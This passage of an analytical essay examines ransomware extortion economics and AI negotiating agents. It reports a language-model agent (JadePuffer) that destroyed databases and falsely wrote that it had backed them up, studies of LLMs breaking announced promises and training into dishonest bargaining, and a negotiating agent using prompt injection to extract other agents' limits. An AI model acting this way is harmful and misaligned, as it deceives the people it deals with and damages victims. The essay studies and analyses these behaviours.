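Police led by Britain's National Crime Agency found such copies when they took over the systems of LockBit, then among the most active ransomware groups in the world. In February 2024 the agency announced that some of the data on those systems belonged to victims who had paid (*International investigation disrupts the world’s most harmful cyber crime group*). In May it added that the group "did not routinely delete stolen data once a ransom was paid" (*LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*).

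The US indictment of Dmitry Khoroshev, whom the Justice Department calls the developer of LockBit ransomware, alleges that he kept copies of paying victims' data after he and his affiliates had promised to delete the data (US Department of Justice, *US charges Russian national developing and operating LockBit ransomware*). Krebs on Security (2024) reports that, according to Justice Department officials, LockBit never deleted any victim's data. It also reports that the group charged separately for a decryption key and for deletion, so some victims may have paid specifically for a deletion that never happened.

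"Never" is hard to establish from seized servers, so the British wording is safer. Still, this is much better evidence about deletion than victims' reports, because investigators could look at what the attacker still held. It covers only one group, LockBit, though a very large one, whose services affiliates used to build more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024.

The affiliates may not have known about the copies, according to the headline of *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them?* (2024), a DataBreaches.net article. If they didn't, an affiliate could have promised deletion in good faith while LockBit's central servers kept the files, and inspecting the code of the affiliate's agent wouldn't have revealed the copies.

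LockBit's public statements about its own conduct were also unreliable. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, the group apologised, provided a free decryption tool and said that it had expelled the affiliate responsible. The National Crime Agency found that this affiliate stayed active, built 127 attacks and received several ransoms.

The agency also found many cases in which LockBit's decryption tool failed and nobody helped the victim who had paid for it. This is consistent with the low failure rates that Meurs and colleagues report. At least 2,110 victims entered some form of negotiation with LockBit. If a quarter of them paid and 9% of those had trouble with the key, there would be nearly 50 such cases.

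The National Crime Agency reported that LockBit still had data from victims who had paid, but did not report that the gang released it. A gang that secretly keeps a copy loses no reputation unless someone finds out, which in this case took a police operation. More recent evidence on deletion is limited. The estimate that attackers kept 68% of their promises in 2025 counts claims of deletion that nobody could verify, and the Gentlemen gang's later extortion of a paying company's clients is a single case.

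### Threats that came to nothing

LockBit also failed to carry out many of its threats. Analyst1's *Ransomware Diaries*, which investigated the group before the police operation, found that it often couldn't publish stolen data and relied instead on empty threats and its public reputation. Graham Cluley's *LockBit's dirty little secret* quotes the investigator, Jon DiMaggio, as saying that over six months many victims refused to pay and LockBit did nothing. Its leak site often announced that a victim's files were public when they weren't.

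LockBit apparently failed to publish victims' data because it was short of storage. In the three-move game, an attacker relents because publishing would do it more harm than good, but LockBit may have wanted to publish and been unable to. The failure led affiliates to complain and some of the best ones to leave for other groups. Victims who didn't know about the failure still had reason to take the threats seriously.

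Sophos' *LockBit in action* also describes the storage problem and adds that in some cases there may have been no data to publish. In one of the transcripts that Meurs and colleagues collected, the Akira group first said that it was preparing a list of the files it had taken, then said a few messages later that it had taken none. The first message, which may have been a template, could have misled the victim. Threats about the price can be empty too. Attackers are said to double the ransom after 48 hours, but experienced negotiators know that they rarely do.

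Other gangs do publish stolen files, as Rhysida did when Berlin refused to pay. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often gangs do this. A count would need to include every victim that refused, and leak sites don't list them all. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware*, which covers a later leak of LockBit's own records, raises the possibility that the group deliberately left some refusals off its site to protect its image. Someone would also have to check that the files were really there, since LockBit's announcements were often false.

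### An attacker that lost its own key

LockBit chose to keep its copies, but in the JadePuffer attack a promise failed through carelessness. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), a report for the security company Sysdig, describes how a language model broke into one server through a known flaw and then attacked a separate production database. The model encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

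The code that encrypted the records generated a random key, printed it once and never stored it or sent it anywhere, so no payment could have recovered them. The agent then deleted entire databases. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed them up to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. The victim therefore couldn't count on restoring the data from a stolen copy, and any threat to publish one might have been empty.

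The payment might not have reached the attacker either. The Bitcoin address in the note appears in tutorials, but it also belongs to a real wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark can't tell whether the model copied the address from its training data or the operator supplied it.

The agent was competent at breaking in. When a login failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. But the key matters only if someone pays, and the agent could encrypt the records and leave a note without saving it. An extortionist who hopes for a ransom has a reason to check that the key is safe, but nothing in the attack suggests that anyone did.

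How much the AI is to blame for this is debatable. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel thinks a person still directed the model and looked distinctly unskilled. People also lost keys before language models existed. The model did, however, enable an unskilled person to get as far as destroying a production database.

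The operator soon fixed the mistake. Later in July, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reported a second attack with the same contact address and a purpose-built encryption program. The program locked each file's key with a public key, so whoever held the matching private key could recover the files. The new note promised a key within 48 hours of contact and threatened to destroy it after seven days. The program had no means of stealing data. Its design shows that the operator could now restore a victim's files, but does not show whether the operator would do so.

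### How careless agents would affect other attackers

If careless agents became common, attackers who keep their promises would lose money as well. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.9 for an ordinary attacker, so that a defender will pay up to 80. If the attacker's agent has lost the key, the defender loses its files whether it pays or not, so paying is worth nothing. If a quarter of attackers have such agents and the defender can't tell which ones, it should pay at most three-quarters of 80, or 60. If half of them do, it should pay at most 40. If three-quarters do, the limit is 20, which is the least that an attacker with a buyer would accept, so no price would leave both sides better off.

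Paying also makes no difference when an agent claims to have stolen data it never copied, because no harm follows whether the defender pays or refuses.

Careful attackers would therefore want to prove that they are different from careless ones. When they have locked files, they can do this by using a smart contract of the kind described earlier or by decrypting a sample, a test that the agent in the first JadePuffer attack would have failed. Neither method works for promises to delete stolen data, so careless agents would do lasting damage mainly to the credibility of those promises, and of promises to decrypt files when the victim pays without asking for proof.

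Market pressure may not remove careless agents quickly. The JadePuffer operator improved its tools within weeks, as one would expect of someone who wanted to be paid. But an operator whose attacks cost almost nothing can profit from the few victims who pay before its reputation spreads, then change its name. Other gangs bear most of the cost, as they did after WannaCry and NotPetya. JadePuffer is only one operator, so its case doesn't show how common such agents are.

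### Decryption and deletion

For decryption, the evidence favours those who expect deals to work. A victim without backups is sure to lose its files if it refuses, so *p* is 1 and the most it should pay is 100*q*. Even if all 20 of the possible problem cases in Meurs and colleagues' data ended with nothing restored, *q* would be about 0.83 and the most the victim should pay would be 83. A price of 60 would stop being worth paying only if the failure rate were above 40%, well over twice the rate in that pessimistic case. These figures describe human attackers up to early 2023, and JadePuffer is a reason not to assume that they hold for attacks run by software.

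The evidence favours the view that attackers will break promises to delete data, but paying can still be worthwhile when they do. Suppose every attacker secretly keeps a copy and would publish after 90% of refusals (*p* = 0.9). Paying 60 is then worthwhile if fewer than three in ten kept copies cause the full harm. If attackers publish after only 70% of refusals, the limit drops to one in ten. If they publish after 60% or fewer, paying 60 isn't worthwhile even if the attacker is certain to delete everything. Nobody has measured either of these rates well, but LockBit's record makes paying for deletion look worse on both counts, since the group kept copies after payments and often published nothing after refusals.

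## Which side learns more when both use AI?

Even an attacker who always keeps its word can lose a deal by demanding more than the defender would pay. AI could prevent some of these failures by helping each side estimate the other's limit. But a side that knows more can also take more of the surplus, so better information may change who gains without producing more deals.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

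In double extortion, the attacker often doesn't know what the stolen files are worth to the defender, and the defender often doesn't know which files, if any, the attacker copied. *Double-sided information asymmetry in double extortion ransomware*, an earlier paper by Meurs and two colleagues, models both uncertainties in a signalling game. In such a game, one player knows something the other doesn't, and the other can draw conclusions from that player's actions. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, an attacker that can't judge the value of the data earns less, demands less and has less reason to escalate. Signs that the data is valuable lead to higher demands and give the attacker more leverage.

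The attacker earns more when it can tell defenders apart. In the running example, some defenders would lose 100 from publication, the rest would lose 30, and a buyer offers 20 for the data. The attacker makes each defender one final demand, and defenders pay anything up to their loss. An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart must choose a single demand for all of them, while one that can demands each defender's full loss.

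| Defenders with 100 at stake | Can the attacker tell? | Demand | Defenders who pay | Attacker's average gain | Defenders' average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 100 | 40% | 52 | 58 |
| 40% | Yes | 100 or 30 | All | 58 | 58 |
| 10% | No | 30 | All | 30 | 30 |
| 10% | Yes | 100 or 30 | All | 37 | 37 |

When 40% of defenders have 100 at stake, better information lets the others, who have 30 at stake, reach a deal too, but they gain nothing because they pay 30 to avoid losing 30. When only 10% have 100 at stake, every defender already pays without better information, so having it only raises the price for those with 100 at stake. Defenders share the benefit only if they have some bargaining power. At the midpoint price, a defender with 30 at stake would pay 25 and save 5.

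The defender's uncertainty about the theft also affects the price. If there is an even chance that the attacker copied nothing, a defender with 100 at stake should pay at most 50, even if it is sure the attacker would honor a deal. A genuine sample of the files raises that limit to 100. The attacker therefore has a reason to show a sample, or to forge one if it copied nothing.

AI could make forgeries easier to produce, since a language model can write a plausible internal memo or file list. It could also help the defender check a sample against its own records. The defender has the advantage here because it knows what its real files look like.

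### What attackers learn from stolen files

The attacker has the advantage in estimating what the defender has at stake, because it may hold the defender's accounts, contracts and insurance policy. FulcrumSec, the group that used AI agents on data from the drug maker Novo Nordisk, claimed to have taken 700,717 files, Uren reports. It said these included five undisclosed drug programmes and private AI models used in drug discovery. After its agents analysed those models, the group said the stolen data could save competitors three to five years of development. Its opening demand was $25 million.

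According to the security firm GuidePoint, whose report Uren summarises, FulcrumSec tells victims what it has taken and why it set the ransom at that amount. If the analysis is right, this reduces both uncertainties in the signalling game. But the valuation comes from FulcrumSec, which gains if the victim believes a high figure. The time a competitor might save by using the data is also a poor measure of the least the attacker would accept or the most the victim would pay. A drug company caught using stolen research would risk prosecution, so the attacker might find no buyer. Novo Nordisk's loss would depend on whether anyone used the data.

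AI also makes it easier to seem well informed. Another group, DragonForce, has claimed during negotiations to have lawyers on staff. GuidePoint believes that the group uses language models to produce plausible pressure, and that the claim about lawyers implies that the group knows the victim's legal exposure. A defender can't tell from fluent legal language alone whether the attacker has found a real problem in the defender's files.

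If AI helps attackers set more accurate demands, the gap between demands and payments should shrink. Figures from Arete (2026), an incident-response firm, are slight evidence of this. Arete reported that attackers used AI to analyse stolen data faster in the first quarter of 2026, when the median demand was lower than in 2025 and the median payment was higher. However, Arete attributes part of the rise in payments to more attacks by the Akira group. The two medians also describe different sets of victims, since many who receive a demand never pay.

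Stolen files can sometimes help the defender too. The Greek news site ot.gr, citing Bloomberg, describes a negotiation between the Qilin gang and a retailer in Montreal. Joe Tarraf, a negotiator at the incident-response firm Surefire Cyber, told the gang that the company was small and had made no profit for two years. An attacker would normally have no reason to believe such a claim, but Tarraf invited the gang to check it in the financial records it had stolen. The retailer paid $175,000. According to Chainalysis, the average payment to Qilin in the previous year was about $360,000. A small company might have paid less than average anyway, so the case doesn't show how much the argument helped.

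An AI agent could check such a claim in minutes, which might save some deals that would fail because the attacker overestimated the victim's means. But this would make things harder for richer victims, because once poor victims can prove they are poor, an attacker has reason to treat silence about money as a sign of wealth. The records also show only what a company can afford, which, as in the Israeli case, may differ from what it would lose without a deal.

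### What defenders learn from past negotiations

The defender has no stolen files from the attacker, so it has to learn from how the same gang treated earlier victims. Most victims have no such experience, but a firm that negotiates for many of them does. Surefire Cyber fed its AI tool 15,000 messages from anonymised transcripts of nearly 1,000 negotiations and linked the messages to each negotiation's opening demand, length, outcome and any final payment. The tool helps the firm's negotiators adapt their approach to a particular gang.

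Karla Reffold, who led the team that built the tool, told reporters that clients who chose to pay between January and September 2026 paid 15% less on average than those who paid in the same months of 2025. She also said the tool had helped cut the time to reach a deal by 30%. In the first half of 2026, negotiators sent an average of nine messages per case, down from 19 a year earlier.

The time saved may matter more to some clients than the lower price. Suppose a company loses 3 for every day its systems are down. Finishing the talks six days sooner saves it 18, while a 15% cut in a ransom of 60 saves it 9.

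These are the firm's own figures, and Reffold acknowledged that factors other than AI may have affected the payments. The comparison also covers only clients who paid, and the mix of those clients may have changed between the years. Suppose ten large clients paid 100 each and ten small ones paid 50 each in 2025. If six of the large clients refused to pay in 2026 and the others paid the same amounts, the average payment would fall by about 14% even though nobody had negotiated a better price. Surefire won't disclose how far it reduces opening demands because it thinks attackers would use the figure to extract more. That is sensible, but it means outsiders can't check whether the negotiators did better or the attackers asked for less.

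Arete's figures slightly support Surefire's claim, since they suggest that ransoms weren't falling everywhere in early 2026. Better evidence would come from comparing similar cases from the same months, handled with and without the tool.

Even if the tool works as well as Surefire reports, it reveals a gang's habits rather than the lowest payment it will accept in the current case. A gang that usually accepts half its first demand may refuse this time because it has found a buyer for the data. It can also change its habits once they start to lose it money. Attackers can study negotiators in the same way. Tarraf learned from the tool that he had telltale phrases, which matters because he usually poses as an employee of the victim. A gang that kept its old chats could search them for phrases that recur across supposedly unrelated companies.

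### A simulation in which both sides improve

A ransomware gang usually deals with many victims, each of which usually deals only with that gang. In *Does AI Benefit Cyberattackers More?*, Li and Liao (2025) explore whether this gives attackers a lasting advantage. They simulated 100 rounds of ransomware attacks by one attacker on nine targets, with AI on both sides.

The targets' data are worth from 100 to 900, and attacking a target costs 20% of its data's value. The attacker's chance of breaking in depends on the ratio of its AI level to the defender's. The chance is 63% by the paper's formula when the levels are equal, 86% when the attacker's is twice as high and 39% when it is half as high. Both sides' AI improves from round to round. The improvement slows with time, but a side learns faster when its opponent is stronger.

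The attacker first demands 40% of the value of a target's data. It raises its next demand to that target by 10% after a payment and lowers it by 10% after a refusal. A target pays whenever the demand is no higher than the value of its data. After nine payments in a row, the demand has risen to 94% of that value, so the attacker has nearly found the target's limit by trial and error.

In the run that Li and Liao present, the attacker's money grew over time, though not steadily. The attacker's AI ended up ahead of six targets and behind three, and profits from the targets with better AI grew more slowly. Li and Liao conclude that AI tends to benefit attackers more. They think this is probably because the attacker learns from all nine targets, while each target learns only from its own dealings with the attacker.

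The growth in profits depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. When the demand is close to the full value of the data, an attack that costs 20% of that value is profitable if more than 20% of attempts succeed. A target's AI would have to be about 4.5 times as strong as the attacker's to push the success rate below 20%. Profits in the simulation would probably rise even if defenders learned considerably faster than attackers.

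The formulas also don't clearly explain the attacker's lead. They multiply the attacker's record of success by a random number between −0.5 and 0.5. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, a better record makes the attacker's progress more erratic but no faster on average. The attacker finishing ahead of most targets is also not among the three patterns that Li and Liao list as appearing in all their simulations.

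The simulation is even less useful for understanding negotiation, because AI affects only the break-ins. The attacker adjusts its demands by 10% however good its AI is. Li and Liao left out bargaining because they expected it to change the size of a particular ransom but not their main conclusions. Their attacker also learns a target's limit by extorting it repeatedly, whereas few of the real victims that Meurs and colleagues studied were attacked again. A target that expected repeated attacks would have a reason to refuse even a demand it could afford, since each refusal lowers the next demand.

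Li and Liao's broader point about shared experience is still plausible. They note that criminals often share tools and information, while companies keep quiet about breaches for legal and commercial reasons. Surefire's tool partly addresses this by letting each new client benefit from hundreds of earlier cases. A simulation in which targets could pool their experience would show how much pooling helps.

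### When the defender's negotiator leaks

A negotiator shared by many defenders can also leak secrets from all of them. Angelo Martino worked on active cases for DigitalMint, a company that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims (TechSpot, *This ransomware negotiator was paid to fight hackers*, 2026). While he was supposed to be helping those victims, he gave attackers details of their insurance policies and negotiating strategy (Cluley, *The ransomware negotiator who was working for the other side*, 2026). He was sentenced to 70 months in prison (Fadilpašić, *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims*, 2026).

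A security bulletin from Tech Jack Solutions (2026) links leaks of this kind to payments of at least $25.6 million by a financial services firm and $26.8 million by a nonprofit. These totals don't show how much the leaks added to the payments, because the victims might have paid large sums anyway.

Knowing a defender's insurance limit is especially useful to an attacker because insurance can make the defender willing to pay more than it stands to lose. Suppose a policy reimburses any ransom up to 80 but doesn't cover the loss of 100 from publication. If the defender alone decides, it would pay up to 180, since only 100 of that would be its own money. An attacker that doesn't know about the policy would expect a midpoint price of 60, which the insurer would cover in full. If the attacker learns of the policy, the midpoint rises to 100, and the insurer and the defender each pay 20 more. An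 insurer that must approve each payment can refuse the higher price, but refusing puts the deal at risk.

Martino was a person, and no one has reported a comparable leak from a defender's AI agent. But Martino could reveal only the cases he had access to, while an attacker that stole a widely used agent could study how it would negotiate for every company that used it. An attacker might also trick an agent into revealing its limit during the chat. A defender can reduce this risk by keeping the limit out of the agent's instructions and having a separate program approve or reject each price. The attacker could then learn about the limit only from the offers the defender makes and refuses.

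### Calculating a price from hidden limits

Zhang and colleagues propose a way for the two sides to agree on a price for a decryption key without revealing their price limits to each other or to a negotiator. Each side enters its limit into a joint calculation. The defender's computer turns the calculation into a garbled circuit, a scrambled version that the attacker's computer can run without seeing the defender's limit. The defender can't see the attacker's limit either, and both sides receive only the resulting price. In tests with both programs on one computer, the calculation took less than 53 milliseconds.

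The method uses chance to set the price, and the two sides agree on the probabilities beforehand. In its simplest version, the rules are as follows:

- If the attacker's reported minimum is no more than half the defender's reported value, the price is half that value.
- If the minimum is more than half the value but no more than the whole of it, a coin toss decides whether the price is the full value or zero. The attacker must hand over the key in both cases.
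- If the minimum is higher than the value, there is no deal.

If the defender reports a value of 100 and the minimum is 20, the price is 50. The other permitted versions use different probabilities, but whenever there is a deal, the average price is half the defender's reported value.

Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that neither side can gain by misreporting its limit, but the proof fails for the attacker. Suppose that the defender's value is 100 and the attacker's true minimum is 60. An honest report leads to the coin toss, which brings the attacker 50 on average for a key it values at 60, an average loss of 10. The attacker would do better to report a minimum above 100, which would prevent the deal and avoid the loss. Zhang and colleagues note that overstating the minimum yields zero, but they don't check whether an honest report yields less than zero. It does whenever the attacker's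 minimum is more than half the defender's value but no more than the full value.

The attacker does better on average by exaggerating its minimum than by reporting it honestly, even though it doesn't know the defender's value when it makes its report. This holds under the paper's own assumption that both limits are equally likely to fall anywhere within the same range. A deal brings the attacker half the defender's value on average, so it wants a deal only if that value is at least twice its own minimum. It can ensure this by reporting double its true minimum. If the range is 0 to 100, an attacker with a minimum of 20 then gains 9 on average, instead of 8 by being honest. With a minimum of 40, doubling turns an average loss of 3 into an average gain of 1.

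The claim of truthfulness does hold for the defender. Under the same assumption, the defender does best by reporting its true value, whether attackers report their minimums honestly or double them.

If attackers do double their minimums, deals happen only when the true minimum is no more than half the defender's value. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier mechanism, by Vakilinia and two co-authors, for the same limit. With this limit, the two sides make a deal in 25% of cases, although a deal would be worthwhile in 50%, and they get 75% of the possible surplus. The simple exchange of sealed offers that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied secures about 84% of it. Changing the probabilities can't make the mechanism produce a deal in every worthwhile case, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to it.

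The mechanism also depends on the attacker obeying the result. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party or a smart contract to exchange the money for the key. But when the price is zero, a smart contract has no payment to withhold, so the attacker has no reason to send the key. If it can keep the key in those cases, even an attacker with a low minimum gains by lying. If the defender values the key at 100 and the attacker's minimum is 20, the attacker gains 30 by reporting honestly. If it reports 70 instead, it has an even chance of being paid 100 and otherwise keeps the key, so it gains 40 on average.

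Finally, the attacker can infer from the price what the encryption was meant to hide. In the simplest version, an attacker that receives a price of 50 can double it to work out that the defender values the key at 100. Unless something binds the attacker to the result, it can then reject the 50 and demand 99.

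## Do language-model negotiators act as the models assume?

An attacker's agent that works out the defender's value from a price of 50 and then demands 99 must understand the procedure, notice that nothing binds it, and foresee what the defender will accept. The bargaining models so far assume agents that reason this well, look ahead to the last move, never take a deal worse than their reservation value, and believe a threat only if its maker would gain by carrying it out. The agents actually in use are language models, which developers trained first on human writing and then to be helpful assistants. Researchers have begun to test how such models play in games where theory makes a clear prediction.

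### Reasoning back from a known end

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests language models in a repeated security dilemma. In each period, two agents simultaneously choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other holds back, next best if both hold back, worse if both attack, and worst if it holds back and is attacked. Games lasted at most ten periods, but agents in the basic version didn't know the limit. Other versions added a third agent, told the agents there were exactly ten periods, or let them post public messages. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) each played every version 20 times.

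| Version | Games with an attack, out of 80 | Attack in the first period | Only one agent attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 52 (65%) | 51 | 25 |
| Three agents | 65 (81%) | 59 | 14 |
| Known end | 80 (100%) | 60 | 28 |
| Public messages | 34 (42.5%) | 33 | 27 |

A known end led to attacks, as backward induction predicts. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version, but all 20 of its games with a known end finished in an attack. The 100% attack rate overstates how many agents reasoned this way, because one attacker is enough to end a game, and in 28 of the 80 games the other agent was still holding back.

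The effect of messages is harder to interpret. Chupilkin attributes it to signalling and reciprocity, but agents chose an action and wrote a message at the same time, and could read each other's messages only from the next period on. Almost all the attacks came in the first period, before any agent had read a message. First-period attacks still fell from 51 to 33, which must be because the agents knew they would be able to talk or because their instructions were worded differently. One-sided attacks, which are the closest thing in this game to taking a ransom and selling the data anyway, rose slightly with messages, from 25 to 27. Only mutual attacks became rarer, falling from 27 to 7.

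How language models respond to a known end matters most for ransoms paid in instalments. In Shavell and Spier's model, a victim can keep an attacker quiet with a series of payments only if the series has no known end. Language models seem to respond to a known end much as this theory predicts, though not all of them do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) studied prisoner's dilemmas and similar games whose instructions stated that there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in the first round and still did so 57% of the time in the last, whereas people usually cooperate 10 to 20% of the time in a last round.

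The two studies' results probably differ partly because a betrayed player in Affonso's games can retaliate in the next round, while an attack in Chupilkin's game ends the game. Fear of being struck first is therefore a stronger reason to attack in Chupilkin's game. Publishing stolen data is also final, so this game is probably the better guide to how an attacker's agent would treat a last instalment. But it had only two actions and no money, and each model played each version only 20 times.

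### Alike in competition, different in cooperation

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another. The other nine were more advanced and played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

In competitive games, such as auctions, all 25 models behaved similarly, scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on an index of competitiveness. But their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Knowing which company developed a model was more useful for predicting its cooperation than knowing its size or reasoning ability.

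Cooperation also changed between model versions. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% to 57%. A firm that has studied a gang's habits over hundreds of negotiations, as Surefire Cyber has, could find its records out of date as soon as the gang changes its model. The experiments' results could also be out of date, because developers have released newer models since.

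Many of the more cooperative models rewarded cooperation and punished betrayal. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a betrayal, which makes a reputation for cooperating valuable. LLaMA 3.3 70B, however, cooperated slightly more often after a betrayal (22%) than after cooperation (14%), so an opponent could profit by cheating it. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma always gives a player a higher payoff in the current round, so punishing a betrayal this way requires no immediate sacrifice. The figures therefore show that some models withdraw cooperation from a cheat, but not that they would carry out a threat at a loss to themselves, as an attacker with no buyer would have to do.

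A model that cooperates in other games doesn't necessarily demand less when it bargains. When the sixteen cheaper models divided a sum between them, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of the total, whether or not they cooperated much in other games. This gives some support to the view that agents will settle, since two sides that each ask for half or less can always agree. However, the game didn't include hostages, a deadline or another buyer.

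Affonso's figures for the advanced models rest on a single trial of each combination, and he didn't test at scale whether a cover story or a stated goal would change the choices. The two parts of the study should also contain about 57,900 trials, but the paper reports 51,906. These problems are too small to explain the gap between 1.5% and 71.5%, but they make smaller differences between models less reliable.

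### Promises that nobody enforces

Extortion depends on whether agents do what they say they will do. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

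How often a model broke its word depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 97% of the time in the diner's dilemma, in which five people split a restaurant bill equally and each gains by ordering the expensive dish. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, it did so 15% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in the effort game but did so 62% of the time in a game where one player must take a loss for the group. Llama's rates ranged from 10% to almost 99%. An attacker's agent that has kept its word in one kind of dealing may therefore break it in another, which weakens any estimate of *q* (the chance that paying prevents the harm) based on the model's general honesty.

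Most agents that broke an announcement had already planned to do so in private. This was true of over 90% of broken announcements in the games where models lied most. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they told each agent to maximise its own outcome and then asked separately what it planned to do and what it would say, which hints that the two could differ.

Some models became more honest with experience. When Claude played the diner's dilemma with copies of itself, it broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and 12% to 28% in later rounds. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout. A victim who deals with a gang only once would face the first-round behaviour.

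The largest losses occurred when different models played together. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3, and if all order the expensive one, each earns 2. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The Llama agent tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one. The gap appeared at once and lasted all ten rounds. Letting the Llama agent hear all the other announcements before making its own left it slightly worse off.

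A defender's agent with this habit would overpay for promises. In the earlier example, an agent that took *q* to be 0.9 when it was 0.3 would pay up to 80 for a promise worth at most 20. The danger is specific to certain games, since mixed groups showed much smaller gaps in games where following an announcement doesn't give money to those who ignore it.

Enforcement might make the negotiators' honesty less important. In an experiment in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents that need each other's help to cross a board first negotiate a contract. In one version, a program enforces a structured contract. In another, the contract stays in ordinary language, and a separate language model reads the whole conversation before each move and judges whether the contract covers that move. Ordinary language suits promises that are hard to write as code, but a vague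 promise can then do as much damage as a lie.

### Reading the other side's program

Program equilibrium requires an agent that can understand the other side's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked models to predict whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the programs' descriptive names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, which matters because several of the schemes for simulating an opponent depend on randomness.

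With an error rate of 12% to 16%, inspection is useful but doesn't remove the need for trust. The test was also easier than inspecting an attacker's program, because the people who wrote these programs weren't trying to hide anything from a reader, and an attacker would be. It covered only a cooperative opponent, but a defender must know what the attacker's program does after a refusal as well as after a payment.

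In a second experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote programs that played against each other and received each other's source code. The researchers gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten rounds, and the agents could rewrite their programs after each round.

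Deceptive agents tried more exploits but didn't substantially outscore their opponents. Honest agents defended themselves well enough to lose only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated which goals would spread if successful agents multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, an honest population and a deceptive one could each last. In a harder coin-collecting game on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score displaced both. So open code made cooperation possible in one game, but cooperation wasn't the only stable result, much as one would expect from Tennenholtz's theorem.

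The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round, then relied more on how the opponent had behaved. A defender usually has no history with an attacker, so it would depend on the inspection alone. The experiment also assumed that each side saw the code the other actually ran, which is the condition an extortionist is least likely to meet.

### Bargaining over a price

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) looks more closely at haggling, comparing language models with a rational benchmark in ordinary negotiations over supply contracts, where each side has private information. Fully rational agents should settle within two rounds whenever a deal is worthwhile. More capable models secured more of the possible surplus and were more reliable at avoiding contracts that left them worse off than no deal. The second finding is more troubling for the theory because it means weaker models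 sometimes sign such contracts. If the defender has only 30 at stake and its agent agrees to 40, the defender is worse off than if the agent had refused.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment so far, in which 253 people each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other, in about 120,000 talks over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer.

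Agents told to be warm reached more deals but got less from each, while agents told to be dominant got more from each deal and were no more likely to reach one. A defender choosing between them has to weigh the size of the settlement against the risk of reaching no deal. Suppose a warm agent would settle nine cases in ten at 60, and a dominant one seven in ten at 50. If the defender has 100 at stake and loses all of it when there is no deal, the warm agent saves 36 on average and the dominant one 35, so a small change in either agent's settlement rate would reverse the ranking.

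Tone has no effect in Nash's and Rubinstein's models, but in the competition, friendly wording changed how often talks succeeded, even though both parties were software. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) had already found in smaller tests that a model could improve its results considerably by using certain behavioural tactics, and that models showed many of the irrational habits of human bargainers.

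In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents bargained without knowing each other's limits and were trained with rewards for the money they made. They became stronger bargainers but less honest. When both sides trained together, the seller got a better deal than the midpoint that Nash's solution predicts, and the two sides' total gain fell below what untrained agents had achieved. The attacker is the seller in an extortion, so if both sides keep training their agents to compete, ransoms could rise and more talks could fail. Defenders would also have more reason to disbelieve what the attacker's agent says.

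### Instructions, hostile messages and refusals

The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages to make other agents reveal their bargaining positions. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left, which lowered its overall ranking but would matter less to an attacker who never expects to meet the victim again. An agent that did best across all the measures combined made a detailed plan before it spoke and had safeguards against disclosing it. That agent reached a deal in 81% of its talks and claimed more value than 93% of the others.

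In an extortion, prompt injection could expose either side's limit, but the attacker probably gains more from learning the defender's limit than the defender gains from learning the attacker's, because the defender's limit is usually much further from the likely price. GPT-4o-mini was a small model in 2024, and newer models may resist prompt injection better.

Even ordinary messages can lead a model away from its owner's interests. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), citing earlier experiments, says that models are especially sensitive to prompts and to other agents' behaviour because their training as helpful assistants conflicts with the demands of competition. The defender's agent has to be unhelpful to the party it is talking to, which goes against much of that training.

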